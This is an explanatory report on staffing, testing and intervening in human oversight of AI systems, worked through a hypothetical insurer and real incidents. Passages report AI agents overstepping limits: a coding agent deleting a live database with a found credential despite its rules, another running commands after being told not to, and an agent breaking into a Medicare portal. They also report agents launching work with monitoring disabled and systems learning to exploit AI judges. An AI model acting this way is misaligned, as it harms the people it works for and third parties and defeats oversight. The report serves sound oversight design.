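At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, each the record of one agent's session. Other AI systems filter and summarise these, and people read about 50, or one in every 2,000 flagged. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week in total, since the monitors flag only one or two in every thousand. People therefore read about one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer.

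At OpenAI, an estimated 0.001% to 0.01% of internal coding sessions went to people for review. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because they cover different systems and may count sessions differently. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform and count only dedicated safety reviews, so they exclude engineers who read an agent's code as part of their ordinary work.

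The insurer's arithmetic shows why neither company has people read everything. At six minutes each, 100,000 flagged transcripts would take 10,000 hours a week, or 250 people working 40 hours each, which a large company could afford. Reading all 50 to 100 million transcripts would take 125,000 to 250,000 people, which it could not afford, and a long agent transcript could easily need more than six minutes.

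Whether 50 is enough depends on how well the AI filters choose them, and there is little evidence on that. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic did not extensively evaluate its summarisation and human review steps, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

Speed matters as well as coverage. Anthropic says that people almost always review a selected transcript within a week, and within a few days early in a model's deployment. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose measuring the delays from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to fix. A manager who recorded only how quickly reviews began would have missed the delay in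 stopping this agent.

A sudden increase in flags could make the delays much longer. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take 100 weeks to read at 50 a week. The example shows the risk of having too little capacity, but the actual wait would probably be shorter, because 50 is the usual number, not the maximum, and a company would presumably bring in more staff during an emergency. Those people would need training and access to the records beforehand.

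### Hiring more reviewers

Hiring more reviewers is the obvious way to handle a growing workload. It keeps the depth of review the same and requires no change to the system, but it is too slow for a sudden surge because new reviewers need training. Motional, for example, trains its remote staff for about 60 days.

Hiring more reviewers may also fail in the long run. Naito defines workload as the number of items multiplied by the review time per item, and argues that review is meaningful only while reviewers have enough time for that workload. If each year the workload grows by a constant percentage and the organisation adds a fixed number of reviewers, the workload will eventually exceed the time they have, however much spare time they had at the start.

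If capacity stays fixed, the time until that happens is:

**t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)**

Here, s is capacity divided by the current workload, and g is the workload's annual growth rate. The insurer's six reviewers can handle 60 claims an hour and receive 40, so s is 1.5. If referrals grew by 30% a year, the reviewers would reach their limit in about a year and a half. Doubling the number of reviewers would delay this by only 2.6 years.

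Slower growth makes a bigger difference. At 10% a year, the original six reviewers would be enough for more than four years. A manager should look at why referrals are growing before approving more hiring.

Naito developed the argument for fields where anyone can submit work, such as patent applications, court filings and scientific papers. Its growth rates are assumed, not measured. Naito accepts that hiring may keep pace where an organisation controls its own caseload. The insurer's claims depend mainly on how many policies it sells, so hiring may be enough for ordinary growth. Hiring is less likely to keep pace at a company whose employees can start any number of AI agents, because the agents' output can grow much faster than the staff.

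### Capping the load and slowing the system

An organisation can instead cap each reviewer's workload. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, with separate limits for each risk tier. When referrals exceed a limit, the organisation must slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

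To detect overload, they suggest tracking how long requests have been waiting, how many approvals each reviewer gives per hour and how long the reviewer looks at each request. They also track how often reviewers escalate or override, and how many planted errors reviewers catch. If reading times and overrides both fall, reviewers may be rushing or suffering from approval fatigue, even if the queue is under control.

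Zoox, which runs robotaxis, has a rule of this kind. It told Markey in a letter that it monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are. If they are overstretched, it makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or moves work to another centre. The letter does not give the workload at which Zoox takes these steps.

In 2025, the computer science section of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, after a surge in submissions that it attributed largely to AI-assisted writing. In 2026, the site limited each person to two submissions a month. Naito cites both measures and also reports that Japan received 82,188 patent applications in one month, about 2.7 times as many as the month before.

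The number of cases can be a poor measure of workload, because some cases take much longer than others. Naito would estimate workload from features that software can count without judging the content, such as pages and citations. The insurer could do the same with the pages and photographs in a claim, then check the estimates against recorded review times.

The insurer might limit each reviewer to eight referrals an hour, which would leave a fifth of their time free. Six reviewers would take up to 48 referrals an hour. If a storm raised the share of claims referred from 20% to 40%, the system would have to slow from 200 claims an hour to 120 to stay within the limit. It could instead keep settling high-confidence claims while referrals waited until the next day. Slowing everything is safer until the model analyst knows why referrals have doubled, because the same cause may have made the high-confidence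 decisions less accurate.

Waiting may harm the people with the most urgent needs. Naito acknowledges that limiting the load can delay access and burden people unequally. The insurer could reduce this harm by moving claims for uninhabitable homes to the front of the queue. In Naito's simulation, based on assumed growth rates, limiting the load delayed overload by a median of three years compared with expanding review alone, so it also mainly postpones the problem.

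### Referring fewer cases

An organisation can reduce referrals by removing their cause. Waymo's blackout marking did this by giving vehicles the missing context. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote requests in 2022 and about 6% in 2026, after it improved its software's ability to change lanes and avoid them. These shares do not show how far the total number of requests fell, but they suggest that fixing one common problem can remove much of the work.

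The insurer should look for similar patterns. If many referrals lack a repair estimate, for example, the system could ask the customer for one before it decides the claim. This would save reviewers time and give the system better information.

Lowering the threshold also reduces referrals, but it increases errors. Suppose 800 claims a day fall below the threshold after the storm and reviewers can read 600. If the other 200 were typical of the lower confidence band, reviewers would get 90% of them right and the system 66%, so letting the system decide them without review would add 48 wrong decisions a day. The insurer could limit the damage by skipping review only for claims where the system was most confident and the sum at stake was small.

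The senior technical leader sets the threshold and decides whether to accept more errors. A shift supervisor with a long queue should be able to slow the system or call for help, but not lower the standard to clear the backlog.

### Using AI to review AI

A second AI system can read every output faster and more cheaply than people can. Anthropic's monitors reduce tens of millions of transcripts to a number people can handle, and the OpenAI monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes. Even an imperfect AI reviewer can help if most outputs would otherwise go unread.

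The main objection is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Reid and colleagues warn that AI judges can make correlated errors or agree too readily. A system that developers train against a judge's scores may also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Pistillo and colleagues add that monitoring may not cover every system, and that agents may evade it. OpenAI's agents, for example, have launched work with monitoring disabled. Making a monitor more accurate does not help detect activity that is not monitored.

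The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate for the insurer. Its system makes 64 errors a day among the 1,600 claims it accepts without review. Suppose an AI checker examines all 1,600 and wrongly flags 2% of the correct decisions, about 31 a day. Reviewers read every claim it flags and judge 90% of them correctly.

| | Checker finds half the errors | Checker finds a tenth of the errors |
|---|---|---|
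| Errors flagged | 32 | 6 |
| Correct decisions flagged | 31 | 31 |
| Extra reviewing time | 6.3 hours a day | 3.7 hours a day |
| Errors corrected | 29 | 6 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 3 | 3 |
| Net reduction in errors | 26 | 3 |

The checker is worth having if its weaknesses differ from those of the claims system. If both misread the same policy clause, the insurer pays for nearly four hours of reading a day to remove about three errors. Buying the checker from a different supplier may reduce shared mistakes but does not guarantee independence, because different models can be trained on similar data.

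Naito raises the more basic objection that if an AI checker can be wrong, someone has to verify it too, and a person who signs off its results without doing so is certifying work that nobody has reviewed. This is a sound argument against treating the checker's approval as human review, but a weaker one against using a checker at all, since human reviewers make mistakes and organisations have to test them too.

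Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI monitors by planting failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts and checking which ones the monitors missed. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, found no comparable public test of the people who read what the monitors flag. They propose planting flaws across all agent activity and measuring the share that gets past both the monitors and the people.

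The insurer could test a checker before buying it, using old claims with known errors. It should count how many of the claims system's high-confidence errors the checker finds, since the threshold lets these through. Once the checker is in use, reviewers should still read a random sample of the claims it passed, because its flags cannot reveal the errors it misses.

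## Stopping, correcting and taking over from the system

Finding a wrong decision prevents harm only if somebody acts on it in time. At the insurer, somebody could change one refusal, or switch the system off and settle claims by hand. Wider interventions stop more errors, but they delay more correct decisions and usually need approval from someone more senior.

### From one claim to the whole system

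The table lists the insurer's interventions, starting with the narrowest. The people who may order them hold the posts set out in "Dividing the work: posts, authority and legal duties".

| Intervention | Trigger | Who may order it | Cost | What must be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one output | A reviewer finds a wrong decision | Claims reviewer | About six minutes, and the risk of changing a right decision | The claim's documents and a working override |
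| Hold a case | A payment looks wrong but the evidence is incomplete | Shift supervisor | One customer waits | A status that blocks payment, with a deadline for deciding |
| Pause one function | Errors cluster in one kind of action, such as automatic payments | Shift supervisor | Up to 160 claims an hour wait | A separate switch for each function |
| Roll back | A recent change caused the fault | Senior technical leader for the software; compliance officer for past decisions | Staff must find and reverse the bad decisions | A saved earlier version, a list of affected claims and a tested way to reverse them |
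| Suspend the system | The fault could affect any decision, or nobody knows its limits | Shift supervisor during the shift; senior technical leader for longer | All 200 claims an hour wait | A stop control that works even if the system does not respond |
| Take over by hand | The suspension will last longer than urgent claims can wait | Head of claims | At least 20 people to keep up | Trained staff, direct access to records and an order of priority |

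The six reviewers on duty could not handle all the claims by hand. Checking a proposed decision takes six minutes, so even at that pace, 200 claims an hour would occupy 20 people without a break. Deciding from scratch would probably take longer. The six reviewers could settle at most 60 claims an hour, leaving at least 140 to pile up every hour. The insurer should therefore plan to settle only urgent claims by hand, such as those for uninhabitable homes, and tell other customers to expect a delay.

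### The time budget

An intervention works only if it takes effect before the harm occurs. In that time, the overseer must notice the fault, understand it, get authority to intervene, and then act.

The insurer's system settles 160 claims an hour without review. Suppose all of these result in payments and a fault makes 30% of them wrong, or 48 an hour. The shift supervisor takes 45 minutes to notice the fault, 15 to diagnose it and 30 to get approval to pause the system. By then, 72 wrong payments have gone out.

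| Arrangement | Time until the pause | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor notices, diagnoses and waits for sign-off | 90 minutes | 72 |
| Supervisor may pause alone after diagnosis | 60 minutes | 48 |
| Supervisor pauses first and diagnoses afterwards | 45 minutes | 36 |
| Supervisor notices within 20 minutes and pauses at once | 20 minutes | 16 |

Giving the supervisor authority to pause the system causes losses only when someone uses it wrongly. An unnecessary half-hour pause would delay 80 claims. If each delay cost a tenth as much as a review, the pause would cost as much as eight reviews. Waiting half an hour for sign-off during a real fault would let through 24 wrong payments. At the earlier figure of five reviews per wrong payment, that would cost as much as 120 reviews. On these figures, the supervisor should pause the system whenever the chance of a real fault is above about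 6%.

Reviewers could notice faults sooner by checking ten random automatic payments each hour, which would take an hour of staff time. If the checks were accurate, a sample would contain two or more errors 85% of the time during the fault but only 6% of the time at the normal 4% error rate. Pausing payments whenever a sample contained at least two errors would still cause a false alarm roughly every other day. The supervisor could keep these pauses short by having reviewers check a second sample while payments wait.

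The insurer can also postpone harm by holding every payment for an hour before releasing it. With the original 90-minute delay before the pause, only payments from the first 30 minutes would go out, and 24 of them would be wrong. If the supervisor could pause the system after an hour without anyone else's approval, none would go out. The hold works only if the pause also freezes payments the system has already approved.

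Managers should time each stage separately so they know which one to speed up. In the OpenAI incident described under staffing, most of the delay came after a person had begun the review, so a faster alarm would have made little difference.

### The school bus: a wrong answer from the overseer

A wrong answer from Waymo's remote staff can turn a safe situation into a dangerous one. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, described an example from Austin, Texas, in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus stopped to collect pupils at about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out.

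An empty Waymo vehicle approaching a school bus from the other direction stopped, as the law required. Its software then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, without a crash.

When the NTSB published its account in March, it had not established why the worker gave the wrong answer. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the worker lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Waymo's use of overseas staff is an unlikely explanation, given the worker's location. A transmission delay of a fraction of a second is also unlikely to be the cause, since the signals were still active when the vehicle moved off.

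The vehicle had time to wait, so a faster answer would not have helped. A wrong "yes" would only have kept it waiting, while a wrong "no" put children at risk. A company could therefore require a second person to confirm any answer that releases a vehicle from a safety stop, and offer "cannot tell" as an answer that keeps it stopped. The insurer could apply the same rule to releasing a very large payment that someone has put on hold.

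The Austin school district had already asked Waymo for a wider intervention, which was to stop driving at usual pick-up and drop-off times. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, cited this request in an email to Waymo that mentioned 19 documented incidents (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

Waymo agreed to a software recall in December 2025 but refused the Texas authorities' request to suspend service because it believed recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The January incident happened while a bus was collecting pupils, so the limited pause the district wanted would probably have prevented it.

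### PocketOS: nine seconds to delete a database

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, described how the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026.

The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletion of data held by Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent used it to delete a storage volume with a single command. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

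Crane acted quickly, alerting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but that was too late to stop a deletion that took nine seconds. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its customers rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway eventually recovered all the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Abdelwahab. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, but the deletion made backups appear unavailable. PocketOS therefore spent more than a day repairing a loss that turned out to be reversible. A backup is much more useful if staff have practised restoring it and know how long that takes.

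Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make that choice obvious. Under either account, PocketOS did not know how much the token allowed, so preparing to use an agent should include listing what each credential can do.

Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the route the agent used did not. Railway has since extended that window to the agent's route, so people have time to notice a mistake that previously became final in seconds, and the agent's other work is not slowed.

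The agent's rules prohibited destructive actions that the user had not requested, but they did not prevent the deletion. Crane argues that such rules are only advisory unless other software enforces them. He cites an earlier case in which a user typed an instruction not to run anything, and a Cursor agent acknowledged it but then ran more commands. An overseer therefore needs a control outside the agent, such as a switch that ends the session and cancels its credentials.

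After the deletion, the agent wrote what Crane called a confession, listing the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the agent wrote it afterwards in response to a question. Railway's record of the command is better evidence of what happened.

### The Medicare breach: a warning after 83 days

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to obtain restricted data from another agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent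 had accessed patients' records or personal information.

Documents released to parliament show how long each stage of the response took:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Breach on 19 June | OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI's internal record | Email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Email | Agency staff first saw it on 11 September | About 36 hours |
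| Email | Agency confirmed the security flaw on 15 September | Five days |
| Email | Prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of it | Nine days |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing records of billions of past runs. Those records included the agent's actions, but nobody at the company had responded to them. By August, it was too late to stop the agent, but another attacker could still have used the flaw in the portal.

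Reid and colleagues distinguish agents by how much control a single organisation has over them. OpenAI could stop its agent, but only the Australian government could repair the portal. When an agent harms an outside organisation, intervening includes warning whoever can limit the damage.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI planned to send a detailed account after completing its investigation, and later acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A first warning needs only the affected system, the time of the incident, what the agent appears to have done and a contact who can answer questions. OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

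The government also lost time because OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* therefore examines escalation between agencies as well as companies' duties to report. An organisation that uses AI agents should keep a list of emergency contacts at its suppliers, partners and regulators, and test whether someone answers.

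### When intervening does harm

Gaube and colleagues cite research showing that human oversight can itself introduce errors and bias, so more intervention is not necessarily safer. The insurer should count harmful overrides, in which a person replaces a right decision with a wrong one, and treat them as an operating risk.

Reviewers can improve the overall result while still overturning many right decisions. Of the 400 claims that the insurer refers each day, the system's proposed decision is right on 264 and wrong on 136. Reviewers raise the number of right decisions to 360. They might do this by correcting 120 errors and overturning 24 right decisions, so one override in six would make a right decision wrong. A manager who saw only the total of 144 overrides might conclude that reviewers had caught 144 mistakes.

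An intervention that helps during a fault can do harm after the fault is fixed. Suppose a fault cuts the system's accuracy on one type of claim to 70%. Sending those claims to reviewers, who are right 90% of the time, improves decisions. If a repair then restores the system's accuracy to 96%, continuing to send them to reviewers makes decisions worse. Every temporary instruction should therefore have an expiry date and a named person who decides whether to renew it.

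Stopping a system can itself be dangerous. Driverless vehicles that stood waiting for help during the San Francisco power cut added to the congestion. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles are designed to reach a safe state, usually by pulling off the road, if they cannot contact remote staff in time. The senator's report points out that this assumes a vehicle can reach that state without help. An organisation should therefore test whether its system can reach a safe state with the connection cut.

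The harm from stopping also depends on what replaces the system. Five other vehicles passed the Austin school bus illegally, including one that followed the Waymo vehicle. They probably had human drivers, so replacing robotaxis with ordinary cars might not have made the road safer. A manager deciding whether to stop a faulty system should therefore compare it with the available alternative. For most of the insurer's customers, the alternative is a long wait.

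The insurer should normally choose the narrowest intervention that contains the fault. If nobody knows how far the fault extends, a short, wide pause is usually safer because the supervisor can narrow it once the cause is clear. A wide pause suits claims, which can wait an hour, but is less suitable for moving vehicles because stopping them all at once could block roads and strand passengers.

### Handover and logging

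When a person takes over a case from the system, each may leave it to the other, or both may act on it. The insurer should lock a claim as soon as the system hands it over, so that the system cannot pay it while a reviewer is deciding. The reviewer should confirm that they have taken responsibility for it.

A short handover record should show:

- what the system has already done, including any payment or message it has sent
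- what it was about to do
- why it stopped, or why someone stopped it
- which facts nobody has confirmed
- when a delay will start to cause harm

The first two items should come from the system's action log. The reviewer should see the original documents before the system's proposed decision, especially when releasing a safety hold. In an end-of-shift handover, the outgoing supervisor should also pass on every pause and temporary instruction still in force.

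The insurer also needs a log of the intervention. It should record when the fault began, when someone noticed it, when they understood it, when someone authorised the action and when the action took effect. The gaps between these times show where the delay arose. The log should also identify who authorised the action, the software version, the reason for the intervention and every claim affected.

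Without that last item, staff have to guess what to roll back. The 90-minute fault leaves 240 payments to examine, of which 72 are wrong. Checking all 240 at six minutes each would take 24 hours of staff time, before anyone asked a customer to return money. Months later, the model analyst should add the final outcome of each intervention, so that the insurer can tell useful overrides from harmful ones.

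### Restarting the system

A company can report a repair as complete while the problem remains. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA covered software released before 5 November 2025 with a defect that could make vehicles pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had updated every affected vehicle.

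Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a vehicle can break the law without being cited. In the January incident, the vehicle stopped correctly, then moved off after a person gave it a wrong answer. A test of whether vehicles stop for buses would have missed this failure, and a software repair alone might not prevent the next wrong answer.

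Before restarting the insurer's system, the senior technical leader should require:

1. a written explanation of the cause, supported by the log
2. a successful test on the claims that went wrong and on a fresh sample of ordinary ones
3. a plan for correcting past decisions
4. a limit on errors that will trigger another pause

The person who made the repair should not be the only one to judge the test. The pass mark should be in writing before anyone sees the results.

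A small test can miss a partial repair. Suppose the insurer checks 50 claims and allows up to five errors. If the fault were still making 30% of decisions wrong, the system would almost certainly fail. If a partial repair had cut the error rate only to 10%, the system would pass about 62% of the time, even though its error rate was still more than twice the normal 4%. With 200 claims and a limit of 13 errors, the partly repaired system would pass only about 6% of the time, and a fully repaired one would pass about 97% of the time. The larger test would take 20 hours, all the spare time six reviewers have in a day.

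If the cause remains unknown, the senior technical leader can restart only the functions that the fault did not affect. For example, the system could draft decisions for people to approve while automatic payments stay off.

A three-hour pause also creates a backlog of 480 automatic payments. If the system processed them all at once and the fault were still there, it could make 144 wrong payments before anyone noticed. The insurer should release them in small batches, starting with urgent claims, and have reviewers check a sample from each batch before the money goes out.

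## Why reviewers miss errors and how to test them

The insurer's expected 94.8% reliability depends on reviewers deciding 90% of referred claims correctly. So far the insurer has only assumed the 90% figure, and people who check AI output often miss errors without realising it.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who could program in Python to oversee a coding agent. Each completed six tasks. In two of them, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions had explained that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect unfixed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed faults when the checks failed visibly.

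### Five reasons reviewers miss errors

**Automation bias** can lead reviewers to trust a system over the evidence in front of them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. A reviewer at the insurer might read a policy that plainly covers flood damage, see that the system has refused the claim, and conclude that they misread the policy.

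**Anchoring** makes people more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own view. This matters most for amounts. A reviewer who sees a proposed payment may adjust it by a tenth, when a fresh assessment would have produced twice the amount.

**Falling vigilance** is the loss of attention that comes from watching for something rare. People get worse at detecting signals as signals become rarer and the watch gets longer, according to research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). The risk is lower in the insurer's referral queue, because the system is wrong on about one referred claim in three. It is higher for reviewers sampling accepted claims, where only one in 25 is wrong, and for a shift supervisor, who may watch the live display for weeks without seeing a serious fault.

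A visible failure seems to restore attention, but perhaps only briefly. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly. When one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect, they fixed only 1 of 11, though that figure comes from six people.

**Approval fatigue** develops only under a steady stream of prompts, such as an agent asking for permission at every step, whereas a supervisor can lose vigilance even when little is happening. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who keep approving just so the agent can continue.

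**Pay and targets** can make it rational to accept a decision without reading it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a simple model. A reviewer gains γ from a right decision, loses β from a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ on deciding independently. If P<sub>AI</sub> is the chance that the system is right and P<sub>H</sub> is the chance that the reviewer would be right alone, the reviewer does at least as well by accepting when:

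**P<sub>AI</sub> ≥ P<sub>H</sub> − λ/(γ + β)**

On referred claims, the insurer's system is right 66% of the time and a careful reviewer is right 90% of the time, a gap of 24 points. Reviewers therefore have a reason to accept the system's decision without reading the claim whenever the effort of reading is at least 24% of γ + β, their personal stake in the decision. A reviewer with a fixed salary and a target of ten claims an hour has almost no stake in any one claim, so professional pride may be the only reason to read it.

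This problem gets worse as the system improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Bastani and Cachon, who conclude that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer. If the insurer paid reviewers only for the errors they found, each bonus would have to cover the effort of about three careful readings in the referral queue, 25 among accepted claims, and 1,000 if the system were wrong once in a thousand claims.

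Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested a similar prediction on 181 professional recruiters hired to review 44 résumés. Recruiters with a better AI read less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues link several of these effects. An agent produces more material than a person can follow, so the overseer takes shortcuts. Because the agent is usually right, the shortcuts seem to work, and the overseer looks less closely and gradually loses skill. If developers then train the agent on overseers' approvals, they reward whatever a tired reader will approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This makes the next round of oversight harder.

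The evidence is stronger for some parts of the argument than for others:

| Part of the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People accept wrong suggestions and anchor on them | Controlled experiments, mostly on single outputs instead of agents |
| People who oversee agents take shortcuts | Developers' accounts of their own work; Dissanayake and colleagues' later experiment supports them |
| Frequent requests cause approval fatigue | Mainly users' own accounts and guidance from AI companies, plus older research on repeated alerts in clinics |
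| Using AI weakens critical thinking | Self-reports, and early measurements of brain activity in people writing essays with AI |
| Training on approvals makes agents harder to oversee | No direct test; an inference from research on AI systems that flatter their users |

The brain measurements show what happened while people wrote with AI, which is weak evidence of a lasting loss of judgement.

Dhanorkar and colleagues, who interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, give the most detailed account of reviewers' shortcuts. The developers rarely watched agents at work. They relied on tests, treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it had done, skimmed its output for anything odd, and trusted it on subjects they did not know. One had released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another felt more confident when two different agents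 gave similar answers, although both could have made the same mistake.

Some of these shortcuts were a sensible use of time. The developers usually gave agents small tasks, which made live monitoring less necessary, and some checked more strictly when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system. The interviews help explain why people take shortcuts, but they cannot show how many errors got through, because developers could not report errors they had missed.

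Critics could reply that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. In the experiment with 36 coders, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. People can apparently improve when they learn what they missed, although practice may explain part of the gain. But participants with more experience of AI agents did no better than the others, so ordinary use of agents may teach people little about checking.

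### What happens when people and AI decide together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated their 2024 meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. The 2024 version combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. The update covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Both express differences in standard deviations so that researchers can compare tasks with different scoring systems. A positive figure means that people working with AI did better.

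| People with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the stronger of the two alone. The second row matters more to a manager who could let the system decide by itself. Its 2026 figure rests on only 171 results, and the experiments varied widely. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two versions reached the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies.

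According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the 2024 analysis found that results varied by task, with losses when people and AI made decisions together and gains when they created content. The combination outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI, but the AI alone usually did best when it was better than people.

This supports the insurer's plan to refer only low-confidence claims, provided that reviewers are better than the system at those. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) similarly found, in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, and that the best policy was to automate confident cases and give uncertain ones to people.

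Organisations may want a person involved for reasons other than accuracy. In an online experiment with 292 people, Sele and Chugunova (*Putting a human in the loop*) found that human involvement made people more willing to use an automated recommendation but made the resulting decisions less accurate.

Experiments in real workplaces show that the rules for review can determine whether it helps. For *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) worked with a Chinese vending machine company whose AI system decides how much stock each machine needs. They randomly assigned 553 workers to one of three rules. Compared with workers who could not override the system, those who could override it freely reduced stock by 1.95%, but sales also fell by 1.19%. Workers who could reduce the stock of at most two products per machine cut stock by 1.28% without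 losing sales, because they chose their overrides more carefully.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes another field experiment, in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. Evaluators with AI recommendations made better decisions than those without. Adding written reasons to the recommendations made evaluators follow them more but did not improve their decisions further.

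In Arizona State University's 2026 interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which some loan officers could see which factors had influenced the algorithm. These officers chose better cases to override, especially when the factors conflicted with each other, though they did not disagree with the algorithm much more often. The officers and the algorithm together did better than either alone, mainly by rejecting fewer good borrowers. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse. The interview gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

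The largest trial in favour of combining people and AI was in breast screening. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 on about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that using AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. Women in the AI group also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but that difference could be due to chance.

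The trial is strong evidence that AI can help radiologists. It had no group screened by AI alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

### When a weaker reviewer should overrule a stronger system

In some tests, AI now outperforms the people who might be asked to check it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared the company's system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

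In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical AI that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, then among 100 patients only the AI would be right in 18 cases, and only the doctor would be right in eight. A doctor who overruled the AI at every disagreement would therefore gain eight correct diagnoses and lose 18. The same calculation on Microsoft's emergency cases gives about nine gained and 42 lost.

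Disagreement alone is therefore a poor reason to overrule a stronger system. The reviewer needs evidence about the particular case, and stronger evidence when the system is more reliable.

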